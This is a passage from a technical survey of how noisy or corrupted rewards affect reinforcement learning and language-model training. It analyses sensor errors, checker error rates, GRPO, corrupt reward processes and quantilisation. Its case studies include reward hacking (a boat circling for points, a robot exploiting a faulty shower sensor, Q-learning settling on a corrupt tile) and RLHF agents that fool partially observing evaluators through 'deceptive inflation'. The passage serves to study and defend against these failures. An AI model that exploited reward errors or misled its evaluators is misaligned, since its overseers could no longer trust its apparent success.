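The effect of jitter depends on the reward formula. Smyrnakis and colleagues also tried a reward that starts at 8 and subtracts weighted squared errors in joint angles, positions and velocities, plus a small penalty for effort. Because squaring has the same curvature everywhere, jitter lowers this reward by a constant on average. For D coordinates with weight w and jitter of standard deviation s, the constant is w·D·s². Like any constant offset, it can change the ranking of policies only if runs can end early.

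The constant can be very large for velocities. If a program computes velocity by subtracting successive positions at 30 frames per second, position errors of 1 cm become velocity errors of about 42 cm per second, with a variance of 0.18 m²/s². Smyrnakis and colleagues gave squared velocity errors a weight of 20 and summed them over 18 coordinates. With that weight, jitter of 1 cm would subtract about 65 from a reward that can't exceed 8. Since they also ended a run when the reward turned negative, almost every run would stop immediately. With their much smaller velocity weight of 0.17, the exponential formula would only fall to 0.59 of its value.

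In the paper's own training, the reward came from laboratory motion capture and only the policy's input came from video, so video errors did not enter the reward measurement. The squared-error reward did slightly better than the exponential one under those conditions, but this provides little evidence about which formula suits rewards measured with a noisy camera.

### Constant bias

If the camera shifts every reading by a fixed vector b, the observed distance from the expert's pose p* is zero when the true pose is p* − b. The reward function keeps its shape, but its peak moves by −b. If the camera places both feet 10 cm too high, a walker gets full reward when its feet are 10 cm lower relative to its torso than the expert's, provided its legs can reach that pose.

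Two feet with errors of 0.10 each have a summed squared error of 0.02, so the true reward of this pose is exp(−5 × 0.02), or 0.90. With a bias of 30 cm, the reward would be 0.41. For small biases, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so a bias of 2 cm lowers the reward by less than half a percent.

Bias also reorders the poses around the peak. The observed squared distance is |e + b|² = |e|² + 2e·b + |b|², where e is the true deviation from the expert and b is the bias. The last term is the same for every pose, so it only rescales an exponential reward, but the middle term depends on the direction of the deviation. For example, a walker with both feet 10 cm too high and one with both feet 10 cm too low have the same true reward of 0.90, but their rewards measured with the biased camera are 0.67 and 1, respectively.

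None of this happens if the same bias affects the expert's recording, because the reward depends only on the difference between the two recordings. Similarly, measuring every keypoint relative to the torso removes errors that shift the whole body, because the program subtracts the torso's position. *SMART* (2026), a system that estimates soccer players' poses, had up to twice the error in players' positions on the pitch when the camera zoomed aggressively, while the error in their joints relative to the body hardly depended on the camera. However, an error in the torso's own position spreads to all the other keypoints.

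Offsets can make up much of the measurement error. Smyrnakis and colleagues reconstructed walking from video and found that the joint angles often differed from the laboratory measurements by an offset that was constant within each trial but different between trials. Removing this offset reduced the typical hip error from 10.6° to 6.4° and the knee error from 12.0° to 8.3°. With motion capture instead of video keypoints as input, the hip error was 4.3° and removing the offset only lowered it to 3.9°, which suggests that most of the offset came from the video. Because the offset varies by trial, it wouldn't cancel between an expert recorded in one trial and a learner scored in another.

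### Zero filling

When keypoint coordinates are measured relative to the torso, the torso is at zero. If a program fills in missing foot coordinates with zeros, it therefore places the foot at the torso. The computed distance between the walker's foot and the expert's foot then equals the distance from the expert's foot to the expert's torso, no matter what the walker did.

Suppose the tracker loses each keypoint independently with probability 0.3. Let d² be a keypoint's true squared error and m² the squared distance of the expert's keypoint from the origin. With a = 5, the average reward is the product over keypoints of

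0.7 · exp(−5d²) + 0.3 · exp(−5m²).

The second term doesn't depend on the walker's behaviour, but it differs between keypoints. It is 0.246 for a thigh close to the torso (m² = 0.04) and 0.002 for a foot a metre away (m² = 1). A missing thigh reduces the reward only slightly, because zero is nearly the correct value, but a missing foot removes almost the entire reward for that moment, even if the foot is exactly where it should be.

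One pose has a squared error of 0.20 at the thigh only, and another has a squared error of 0.15 at the foot only.

| Pose | True reward | Average reward with zero filling |
|---|---|---|
| Thigh wrong by 0.20 | 0.368 | 0.503 × 0.702 = 0.353 |
| Foot wrong by 0.15 | 0.472 | 0.946 × 0.333 = 0.315 |

Zero filling moves the second pose from the highest rank under the true reward to the lowest. A policy that holds the first pose throughout would then rank above one that holds the second, so zero filling reorders policies as well as individual moments.

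These errors are very large for a thigh 20 cm from the torso, but the same effect occurs with small errors. Near the perfect pose, zero filling gives a thigh error 74% of its proper weight and a foot error 99.7%. It therefore reverses the order of the two errors whenever the squared thigh error is between 1 and about 1.35 times the squared foot error. For example, an 11 cm thigh error and a 10 cm foot error fall within that range.

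The perfect pose still has the highest average reward, because each factor peaks at d² = 0, so the errors do no harm to a walker that can match the expert exactly at every moment. But a walker that has to compromise, because its body differs from the expert's or training stops early, will put too much effort into matching the expert's feet.

The program can avoid this by leaving out missing keypoints and averaging the squared errors of the rest. The two poses above then score 0.674 and 0.736, in the correct order. Both scores include full reward for the 9% of moments when both keypoints are missing; with seven keypoints, the tracker would lose all of them only about twice in 10,000 moments. The calculation assumes that the tracker loses every keypoint equally often in every pose. If a pose hides the foot, an error in the foot's position does not lower the reward.

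### A success detector that checks repeatedly

A robot has to lift an object above a threshold height. A program reads the object's height from a camera 20 times during a run, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If any reading is above the threshold, the program gives a reward of 1.

One policy holds the object 1 cm below the threshold for the whole run and never succeeds. Each reading has a 0.159 probability of being more than 1 cm too high, so the probability that at least one of 20 readings exceeds the threshold is 1 − 0.841²⁰, or 97%, and the policy's average reward is 0.97. Another policy lifts the object well above the threshold in 90% of runs and drops it in the rest, so its average reward is 0.90. The learner therefore ranks the policy that never succeeds above the one that succeeds in 90% of runs.

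| Height below the threshold | Success on a single check | Success on at least one of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 16% | 97% |
| 2 cm | 2.3% | 37% |
| 3 cm | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The curvature here comes from the rule that one success is enough, because the result then depends only on the highest of 20 noisy readings. The highest of 20 such errors averages about 1.9 cm, so the hovering object appears to reach almost 0.9 cm above the threshold. Checking more often increases this overestimate.

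Combining the readings differently removes most of the problem. If the program averages all 20 readings and compares the result with the threshold, the standard deviation falls to 0.22 cm, and the hovering policy succeeds about 4 times in a million. If the program requires three consecutive readings above the threshold, the policy succeeds in 6% of runs. Averaging would also require the robot to keep the object up for most of the run, which may not be what the designer wants.

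*Rate or Fate?* (2026) also finds that a checker with fixed error rates is safe if its false-positive and false-negative rates sum to less than one. This detector's false-positive rate isn't fixed, because it depends on where the policy holds the object.

### Errors that persist

In the derivations for jitter, zero filling and the success detector, each reading gets a new random error. But pose estimators often make the same mistake for many frames in a row. In *SmoothNet*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that most video frames have only slight errors, while rare or partly hidden poses cause large errors in several joints for a whole sequence of frames. They distinguish rapid jitter from the biased error that remains after smoothing. On one dataset of dance videos, their method reduced the frame-to-frame acceleration error by 87% but the position error by only 9%, so most of the position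 error was not rapid jitter.

The averaging argument can still hold when errors persist, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its terms are independent. An error's effect depends on how long it lasts. One example is an offset with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each of the walker's 14 coordinates.

| The channel draws a new offset | Average reward the learner optimises | Consequence |
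|---|---|---|
| At every frame | 0.51 · exp(−4.55d²) | Nearly a rescaling |
| At the start of every run | 0.51 · exp(−4.55d²) | The same ranking, but noisier returns |
| Once, before training | exp(−5·\|e + b\|²) | The best pose moves by −b |

The second row applies when the policy can't sense the offset and the reward doesn't determine when a run ends. Returns become noisier because errors no longer cancel within a run. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, the standard deviation of the total error is about 32 times that of a single error if the errors are independent, and 1,000 times if the same error repeats at every step. In the last row, the offset was random only before training began, as with a badly mounted camera. For the learner it is a constant bias, so averaging over more runs won't remove it.

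If the height error stays the same throughout a run, 20 checks give the hovering policy no more chance of passing the success detector than one check does. The detector then records a success in 16% of hovering runs instead of 97%, and the policy that really lifts the object ranks first again. If the error stays the same throughout training, there is a 16% chance that the camera reads high enough for the detector to record a success on every hovering run.

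The averaging argument must be modified when the error depends on earlier events. Suppose the tracker loses a foot when the legs cross and takes ten frames to find it again. Two policies can then reach the same state, one with the foot lost and one without, and receive different average rewards there, so no single function r̄(s, a) describes the channel. The argument holds again if the state includes the tracker's condition, and the ten frames of reduced reward then lower the value of the action that crossed the legs.

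Reusing the last known position causes an error that grows with the length of the gap in tracking. A foot that swings forward at 2 metres per second relative to the torso moves 6.7 cm between frames at 30 frames per second. If the tracker loses 30% of readings independently, the position used is on average 0.43 frames old, an error of about 3 cm. After a gap of ten frames, the error can reach 67 cm. The error is also larger for a faster foot, so the reward favours slow movement.

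Smoothing the readings over time has a similar drawback. In Fan's tests, a light filter cut the number of sudden jumps by 9–10% for two of the models without lowering accuracy. Stronger filters can distort the movement itself. *SMART* trained a smoothing network but left it out of the final system. The network reduced joint errors by 22% on the validation data but worsened the competition score because it smoothed away fast actions that were rare in its training data. A reward computed from such readings would score a fast kick as a slower, smaller one, so a learner copying an accurately recorded expert would have to exaggerate the kick to match it.

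## The view that noisy rewards slow learning without redirecting it

The view that noisy rewards mostly slow learning is strongest when a checker marks each run as either a success or a failure, because a single number then determines whether the policies keep their ranking.

### One number for a faulty checker

Let the true reward r be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The checker rewards a failure with probability FP and withholds the reward from a success with probability FN. Suppose these probabilities depend only on whether the run succeeded. A success then earns 1 − FN on average and a failure earns FP, so

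average observed reward = FP + J · r, where J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is Youden's index, the checker's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate (FP). A policy that succeeds with probability s earns an average reward of FP + J · s. FP is added once per run, so without discounting it can't affect the ranking. A positive J rescales the reward but preserves the ranking, J = 0 erases the signal, and a negative J reverses the ranking.

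With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.5. The table compares this checker with two worse ones.

| Policy's success rate | FP 20%, FN 30% (J = 0.5) | FP 50%, FN 50% (J = 0) | FP 60%, FN 50% (J = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The first checker ranks the policies correctly but halves the differences in their average rewards. Two policies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time differ by 0.10 in true reward but by 0.05 in observed reward. Since the number of runs needed to detect a difference scales with the inverse square of its size, a learner needs about four times as many runs to distinguish them.

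Checkers used in practice often have a J well above zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a standard test of mathematical problem solving. A program that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J was about 0.50. These error rates come from fixed collections of answers and could change as a model in training starts to write different ones.

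### Noise in the policy gradient

Independent zero-mean noise leaves REINFORCE's estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, correct on average. *On Training in Imagination* also limits how much such noise can raise the estimate's variance. If the noise in each reward has variance σ² and the estimate uses K runs of H steps, the increase is at most

σ² · H · W² / (K(1 − γ)²).

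Here W² measures how strongly the log-probability of an action responds to the policy's parameters.

A checker can only overrate failures and underrate successes, so its errors don't average to zero for either group. But its verdict equals FP + J · r plus a remainder that does average to zero for both. The constant FP doesn't affect the average gradient, so the estimated gradient averages J times the true one. If J = 0.5, that average points in the same direction as the true gradient and is half as long.

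This gives designers a reason to accept noisy rewards. Suppose scoring one run costs c and leaves noise with variance σ²(c). Under a fixed scoring budget, the limit on the extra variance is proportional to c · σ²(c). Averaging the scores of two independent annotators doubles the cost and halves the variance, so the product stays the same. Scoring twice as many runs with one annotator each reduces the noise equally, and it also averages out random variation between runs. If some noise remains however much a designer spends per run, the cheapest scores give the lowest limit.

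Experiments on simulated robots partly support this view. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation between 1 and 2 to every reward. With noise, average scores rose from 2,123 to 2,699 on the one-legged Hopper and from 2,621 to 2,736 on the running HalfCheetah, but fell from 2,222 to 2,049 on Walker2d. The improvement on Hopper may come from extra exploration. On Reacher, a simulated arm, the score fell from −4.9 to −10.1. Reacher's rewards total only about −5 over a whole run without noise, so noise of this size at every step is much larger than the reward.

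### How fast wrong answers disappear

*Rate or Fate?* turns the argument about J into a prediction of how quickly a language model learns. It analyses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
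4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average, so their average advantages differ by J/σ(p), where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. It equals √(q(1 − q)), with q = 1 − FN − J · p, the share of answers that the checker rewards. For large groups and a small learning rate η, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

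dp/dt = −η · (J / σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice because a group must contain both right and wrong answers before training can compare them, and because a probability near 0 or 1 changes only slightly when the model's parameters change.

Under this equation, if p starts between 0 and 1, it falls towards 0 when J is positive, stays where it is when J is zero, and rises towards 1 when J is negative. As long as J is positive, its size affects how fast p falls but not where it ends up. If the model never answers a question correctly, p stays at 1 under any checker, because training has no right answer to reinforce.

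The slowdown can be larger than the rough doubling of training steps that *Rate or Fate?* estimates for J = 0.5. In the paper's own equation, that estimate holds only while about half of the answers are wrong. Solving the equation for 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, starting from p = 0.5, gives the following.

| Share of wrong answers to reach | Training steps, compared with a perfect checker |
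|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times as many |
| 1% | 5.1 times as many |
| 0.1% | 15 times as many |

False negatives cause most of this delay. With a perfect checker, the rewards vary less as the answers improve, and dividing by their shrinking standard deviation magnifies the remaining differences. False negatives keep the rewards varying even when every answer is right, so the magnification stops. The share of wrong answers then falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t². A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps gets a less accurate model, even though training was improving it.

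Noise can also lower the final accuracy. Developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles where the penalty balances the push from the reward. A smaller J weakens that push, so the model keeps more of its wrong answers however long training lasts.

### The code-generation experiment

To test the equation, *Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. Unit tests judged each program, and the experimenters randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen error rates. Training ran for 1,410 updates on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. The table shows the average accuracy of five training runs per setting on 594 other problems. Before training, the model scored 12.8%.

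| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicts the direction of every change. The experiment is a weaker test of the claim that noise doesn't change what the learner converges to, because every noisy setting with a positive J still performed worse than the clean one when training stopped. Either slower learning or a lower limit on performance would produce this gap.

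The collapse at J = −0.1 was also much faster than the equation predicts. At the model's starting accuracy, accuracy should change less than a seventh as fast at J = −0.1 as at J = 0.7, yet it fell by 12.6 points at J = −0.1 and rose by only 5.8 at J = 0.7. This may be because the training software gives zero reward to answers over the length limit. If the model writes longer answers as it deteriorates, the limit adds false negatives and lowers J further.

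In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives lowered accuracy by 1.4 points more than false negatives did, or about eight problems out of 594. J is the same in both settings, so it can't explain the difference, but the standard deviation in the equation can. When most answers are wrong, frequent false positives make the rewards vary widely, and dividing by a large standard deviation shrinks every advantage. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the equation predicts that the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives if groups are very large, and about 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight.

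The setting without false negatives did worse, but *Rate or Fate?* interprets the result as support for its prediction that errors eventually disappear faster when there are no false negatives. That prediction applies to a late stage, when nearly all answers are right, and this model never came close to that stage.

### Undoing the errors

The surrogate values that repaired the three-valued reward in an earlier example come from a general method. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li arrange the probabilities of all possible errors in a table and invert it as a matrix. For the checker with 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, this means finding a value x to replace each observed 0 and a value y to replace each observed 1, such that

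0.8x + 0.2y = 0 for a failure, and
0.3x + 0.7y = 1 for a success.

The solution is x = −0.4 and y = 1.6. In general, x = −FP/J and y = (1 − FP)/J, so the correction is impossible when J = 0 and produces very large rewards when J is close to zero.

The correction restores the right average but doesn't recover lost information. In the example, the gap between the two rewards grows from 1 to 2, which doubles both the signal and the noise, so the learner needs as many runs as before. Under GRPO the correction has no effect when J is positive, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels it. It helps more when J is negative, or when the reward has three or more values that the errors distort unevenly.

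Inversion also requires a finite list of possible rewards and a table of known or estimated error probabilities. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* relaxes both conditions. Its method trains a neural network, the critic, to predict which interval of the reward range the observed reward will fall into, given the state, the action and the next state. The method then treats the most likely interval as the correct one and moves the observed reward into it.

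An extended version also estimates how many intervals to use. It trains several critics, each with a different number of intervals, and compares their prediction errors. These errors rise with the number of intervals until that number matches the structure of the corruption, then level off.

In one test on HalfCheetah, the experimenters divided the rewards into ten intervals and moved half of the rewards into the wrong interval. PPO without correction scored 948, against 2,621 on clean rewards. The extended critic brought the score back to 2,259. Inversion scored only 763, although it was given the true error table. The paper suggests that inversion did poorly because it ignores the state, so it can't pool information from similar situations, and because it depends on a scaling setting that is hard to choose. The scores don't separate the effect of slower learning on the uncorrected result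 from the effect of a changed ranking.

The critic still relies on the correct reward being the one the channel reports most often. A checker with no false positives and 70% false negatives has a J of 0.3, so a learner can still improve using its uncorrected rewards. But the critic would learn that successes usually earn 0 and replace the occasional 1 with 0, erasing the signal. For a success-or-failure reward, the critic needs both error rates to be below 50%, which is stricter than J > 0. It also can't correct a camera that misjudges the same pose the same way every time.

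### Random flips in mathematical training

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence of tolerance to noisy rewards in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO and flipped the checker's verdicts for a random share of the questions. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500. Its best score during training was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% when 40% of questions had flipped verdicts. Training collapsed when 50% of questions had flipped verdicts.

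A flip rate of 40% gives an average J of only 0.2, but the result is weaker support for the view than that suggests, because Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on all four of the model's answers to each question they flipped. The checker was therefore always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the other 40%. The model must have improved because what it learned from the correctly scored questions carried over to the rest.

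A second experiment suggests that the model needed little information about correctness. Lv and colleagues rewarded it for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. It reached 70.21% before it began reconsidering its work so often that it ran out of space to give an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training, and that the reward only had to bring the ability out. As with the Hopper agent that learned from a constant reward, the high scores are weak evidence about the reward. The collapse at 50%, where the verdicts were completely random, shows that they still mattered.

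A positive J does not guarantee success in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped verdicts. J was then 0.4, twice the value at which Qwen2.5-7B still learned, and the theory predicts that learning would only slow down.

Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning. The theory is compatible with this explanation because it describes the average update, whereas a real training run makes a limited number of noisy updates. A model that rarely answers correctly gets little useful signal from each batch, but flipped verdicts add just as much noise. Since all four answers to a question share the same flip, this noise doesn't cancel within the question either.

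Lv and colleagues expected that flipping the verdicts on single answers would only slow training, so they didn't do it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of code generation in which single flips did more harm than flipping whole groups of answers. Flipping whole groups up to 15% of the time kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

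Group normalisation could explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group gives each of them a reward of 1, and subtracting the mean turns every reward to zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, at least one of the eight answers is rewarded in 57% of such groups, and training then reinforces wrong answers picked at random. The derivation of J assumes independent flips, so the results for whole questions overstate how much independent noise a model can tolerate.

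The harm from independent flips also varies widely with the model and the training method. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study used a fixed training length and a KL penalty, and the theory predicts that flips will lower final accuracy under either condition. The study also left out PPO's usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring that limit in a short test raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

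Lv and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors by training Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions with reward models (neural networks that score answers) of different accuracy. The model trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate only 4% above the one trained with a 75%-accurate reward model, but it clearly beat the one trained at 65%. If the errors were equally common in both directions, the three values of J would be 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. All are positive, yet the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 hurt performance far more than the drop from 0.7 to 0.5. The theory can explain this by the fact that training stopped after 200 steps, but only if the reward model's errors were random, and a neural network's errors usually depend on what the answer looks like.

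## The view that errors tied to behaviour create a different objective

If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, more training data won't average out the error, because it recurs with each long answer. Training then reinforces writing long answers. Everitt and colleagues developed their theory for errors of this kind. In their example, a robot's faulty sensor gives maximum reward when the robot stands in the shower, so standing there is the best policy under the observed reward.

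### Rewards that are wrong in particular states

A task is usually described by its states, actions, dynamics and true rewards. The theory adds a corruption function C_s for each state s, which turns the true reward r into the observed reward C_s(r). All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the shower, C_s(r) = 1 whatever r is, while in a room where the sensor works, C_s(r) = r. Everitt and colleagues call a task with such corruption functions a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

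The model also covers mistakes in the reward formula. Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. If the designer's true reward is the boat's final position, the observed reward is far too high on that loop and roughly right elsewhere. The effect on the learner is the same as in the shower example, even though no sensor failed.

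The agent knows the set of worlds it might be in, but not which one it is in. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have over t steps in any of these worlds.

### Mirror worlds

Without further assumptions, no agent can do well by this standard. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to spend in the shower or in the kitchen, where it bakes cakes. Its sensor shows 1 in the shower and 0.6 in the kitchen.

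| Place | Observed reward | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption functions change so that the sensor still shows the same numbers. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends all 100 steps in the shower, it loses nothing in the first world and 40 in the mirror world, and the reverse is true if it spends them all in the kitchen. If it divides its time equally, it loses 20 in each world, and no other division brings both losses below 20.

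The general proof works the same way. A policy's true returns in a world and in its mirror add up to t, so the best policy in one is the worst in the other. Any policy's regrets in the two worlds therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, and at least one of them must be at least half that gap. Applying this to the world with the largest gap shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum possible. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. It holds however much the agent explores or computes, provided that every reward function and every corruption function is possible.

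A success checker that is wrong every time has J = −1 and is the exact opposite of a perfect checker. Using the result that a positive J preserves the ranking therefore requires knowing that J is positive, which can't be determined from the observed rewards.

### Few corrupt states instead of small errors

A designer could rule out most mirror worlds by assuming that the observed reward never differs from the true one by more than some small ε. The errors could then raise the learned policy's observed reward by at most ε per step and lower the best policy's by at most ε, so the learner would lose at most 2ε per step. Everitt and colleagues rejected this assumption because all their examples, including the shower, violate it.

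They limit the number of corrupt states instead. The designers guarantee that certain states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the agent. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt, but the observed rewards in these can be wrong by any amount. Everitt and colleagues also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can travel between any two states and stay in any state, and good states are common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a fifth have 0.8 or more, and so on.

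Even under these assumptions, two natural agents can fail almost completely. One maximises the observed reward. The other assigns a probability to each possible world, treats the observed reward only as evidence for updating these probabilities, and maximises the expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that for some sets of worlds, both agents lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states.

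For example, ten risky states might show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The second agent treats high observed rewards as probably genuine, so it settles in the state that shows 1. But in one possible world the sensor is wrong in just two states, showing 1 where the true reward is 0.1 and 0.1 where it is 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less reward per step than it could, for ever. Further exploration can't reveal the error, because a world with a perfect sensor would show the same ten numbers. Different initial beliefs might lead the agent to settle elsewhere, but some other possible world would make that choice just as bad.

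This agent does as well on average as its initial beliefs allow. If those beliefs are roughly right, it may do very well. The theorem is about an agent whose beliefs are wrong and whose observations can never correct them.

### Feedback from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a robot's reward sensor breaks in the shower, that sensor is still its only source of information about the reward for being there. The first remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose is decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

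They illustrate this with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent is given the information that at most one state is corrupt. In the ordinary setting, it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, because at most one reading is false. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives readings of both rewards in each state. If the readings are 0 and 1 in both states, those must be the true rewards, because any other pair would mean both states were corrupt.

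In general, the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it receives feedback about each state from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so the majority is right. The average loss per step of an agent that reasons about corruption then shrinks to zero.

This guarantee requires the error to depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, not on which state the feedback describes. A sensor that short-circuits in the shower meets this condition, but a camera that loses sight of a walker's foot whenever the walker's legs cross does not, because replaying the same footage elsewhere would repeat the mistake. A second camera on the walker's other side would help more than replaying the footage. A person who is mistaken about showers would also give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority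 vote would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

They expect occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor to meet the condition, because the agent can receive them in the laboratory. Stories about what people value could also meet it, because they can describe any state and the agent can hear them in many places. Learning by watching a person act is a borderline case, because the person's choices mostly reveal the value of states the person can easily reach. The agent may therefore have to rely on what it sees in a corrupt state.

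### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy needs no extra feedback. An agent that always goes to the state with the highest observed reward will go to a corrupt state whenever that state shows the highest number. Everitt and colleagues adapt quantilisation, an idea of Jessica Taylor's, to avoid this:

1. The agent explores until it has visited every state.
2. It lists all the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ.
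3. It picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt, every state is risky, and good states are as common as in the easy environment. With δ = 0.968, at least 32 states are on the list, so the agent picks the corrupt one with a probability of at most 1/32. Otherwise it earns at least 0.968 per step. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94, a loss of at most 0.06 per step. With the best choice of δ, the general bound on the loss is

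1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states.

The bound requires few corrupt states and many good ones. If the only states above the threshold are corrupt, picking one at random doesn't help. The method also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state whose observed reward is almost as high. An agent that occasionally tries a random action will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilising agent chooses each state half of the time.

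In most real tasks, an agent can't earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a general version of the quantilising agent that chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states. This version is impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy first, and its guarantee is often weak. They speculate that a quantilising agent would do well in the boat race, because circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. By giving up about 20% of the observed reward, the agent could choose from a large range of winning policies.

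They tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The softmax version chooses actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher estimates.

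| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent almost all of its time on the corrupt tile, but its training looked successful because its average observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings. Adding more goal tiles didn't help, because the corrupt tile still had the highest observed reward.

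With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agents did about as well as the theory predicted. An agent choosing at random among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile earns 0.72 on average. With one goal tile, the average should be 0.45 for all three thresholds, since each admits the same two tiles. The actual results of 0.378, 0.133 and 0.049 differ too much for chance to explain, so the differences probably come from how the agents explored or estimated the rewards. Results also varied widely between runs, because a quantilising agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there.

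### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A human judge can be wrong even if every instrument in the reward channel works. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, the evaluators sometimes believed it was grasping the ball and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

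Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs and a program fits a reward to their choices. The agent sees the full state, but the evaluator sees only an observation O(ξ) of each run ξ. From this the evaluator forms a belief B, which assigns a probability to each run ξ′ that might have taken place. The return as the evaluator believes it is

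G_obs(ξ) = Σ B(ξ′ | O(ξ)) · G(ξ′),

where G is the true return and the sum covers all possible runs.

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's mistakes in comparing believed returns follow a known formula, so unlimited comparisons are enough to determine G_obs up to a constant. But G_obs still contains the evaluator's false beliefs. Training therefore looks for the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the highest true expected return J.

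An evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and the dynamics, and reasoned perfectly, would be right on average, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Such an evaluator could work out the policy's expected return without watching the agent.

The overestimation error of a run is G_obs − G if the evaluator overrates the run, and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs if the evaluator underrates it, and zero otherwise. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors over a policy's runs. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the learned policy with a truly best one:

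- Deceptive inflation: the learned policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the learned policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J.

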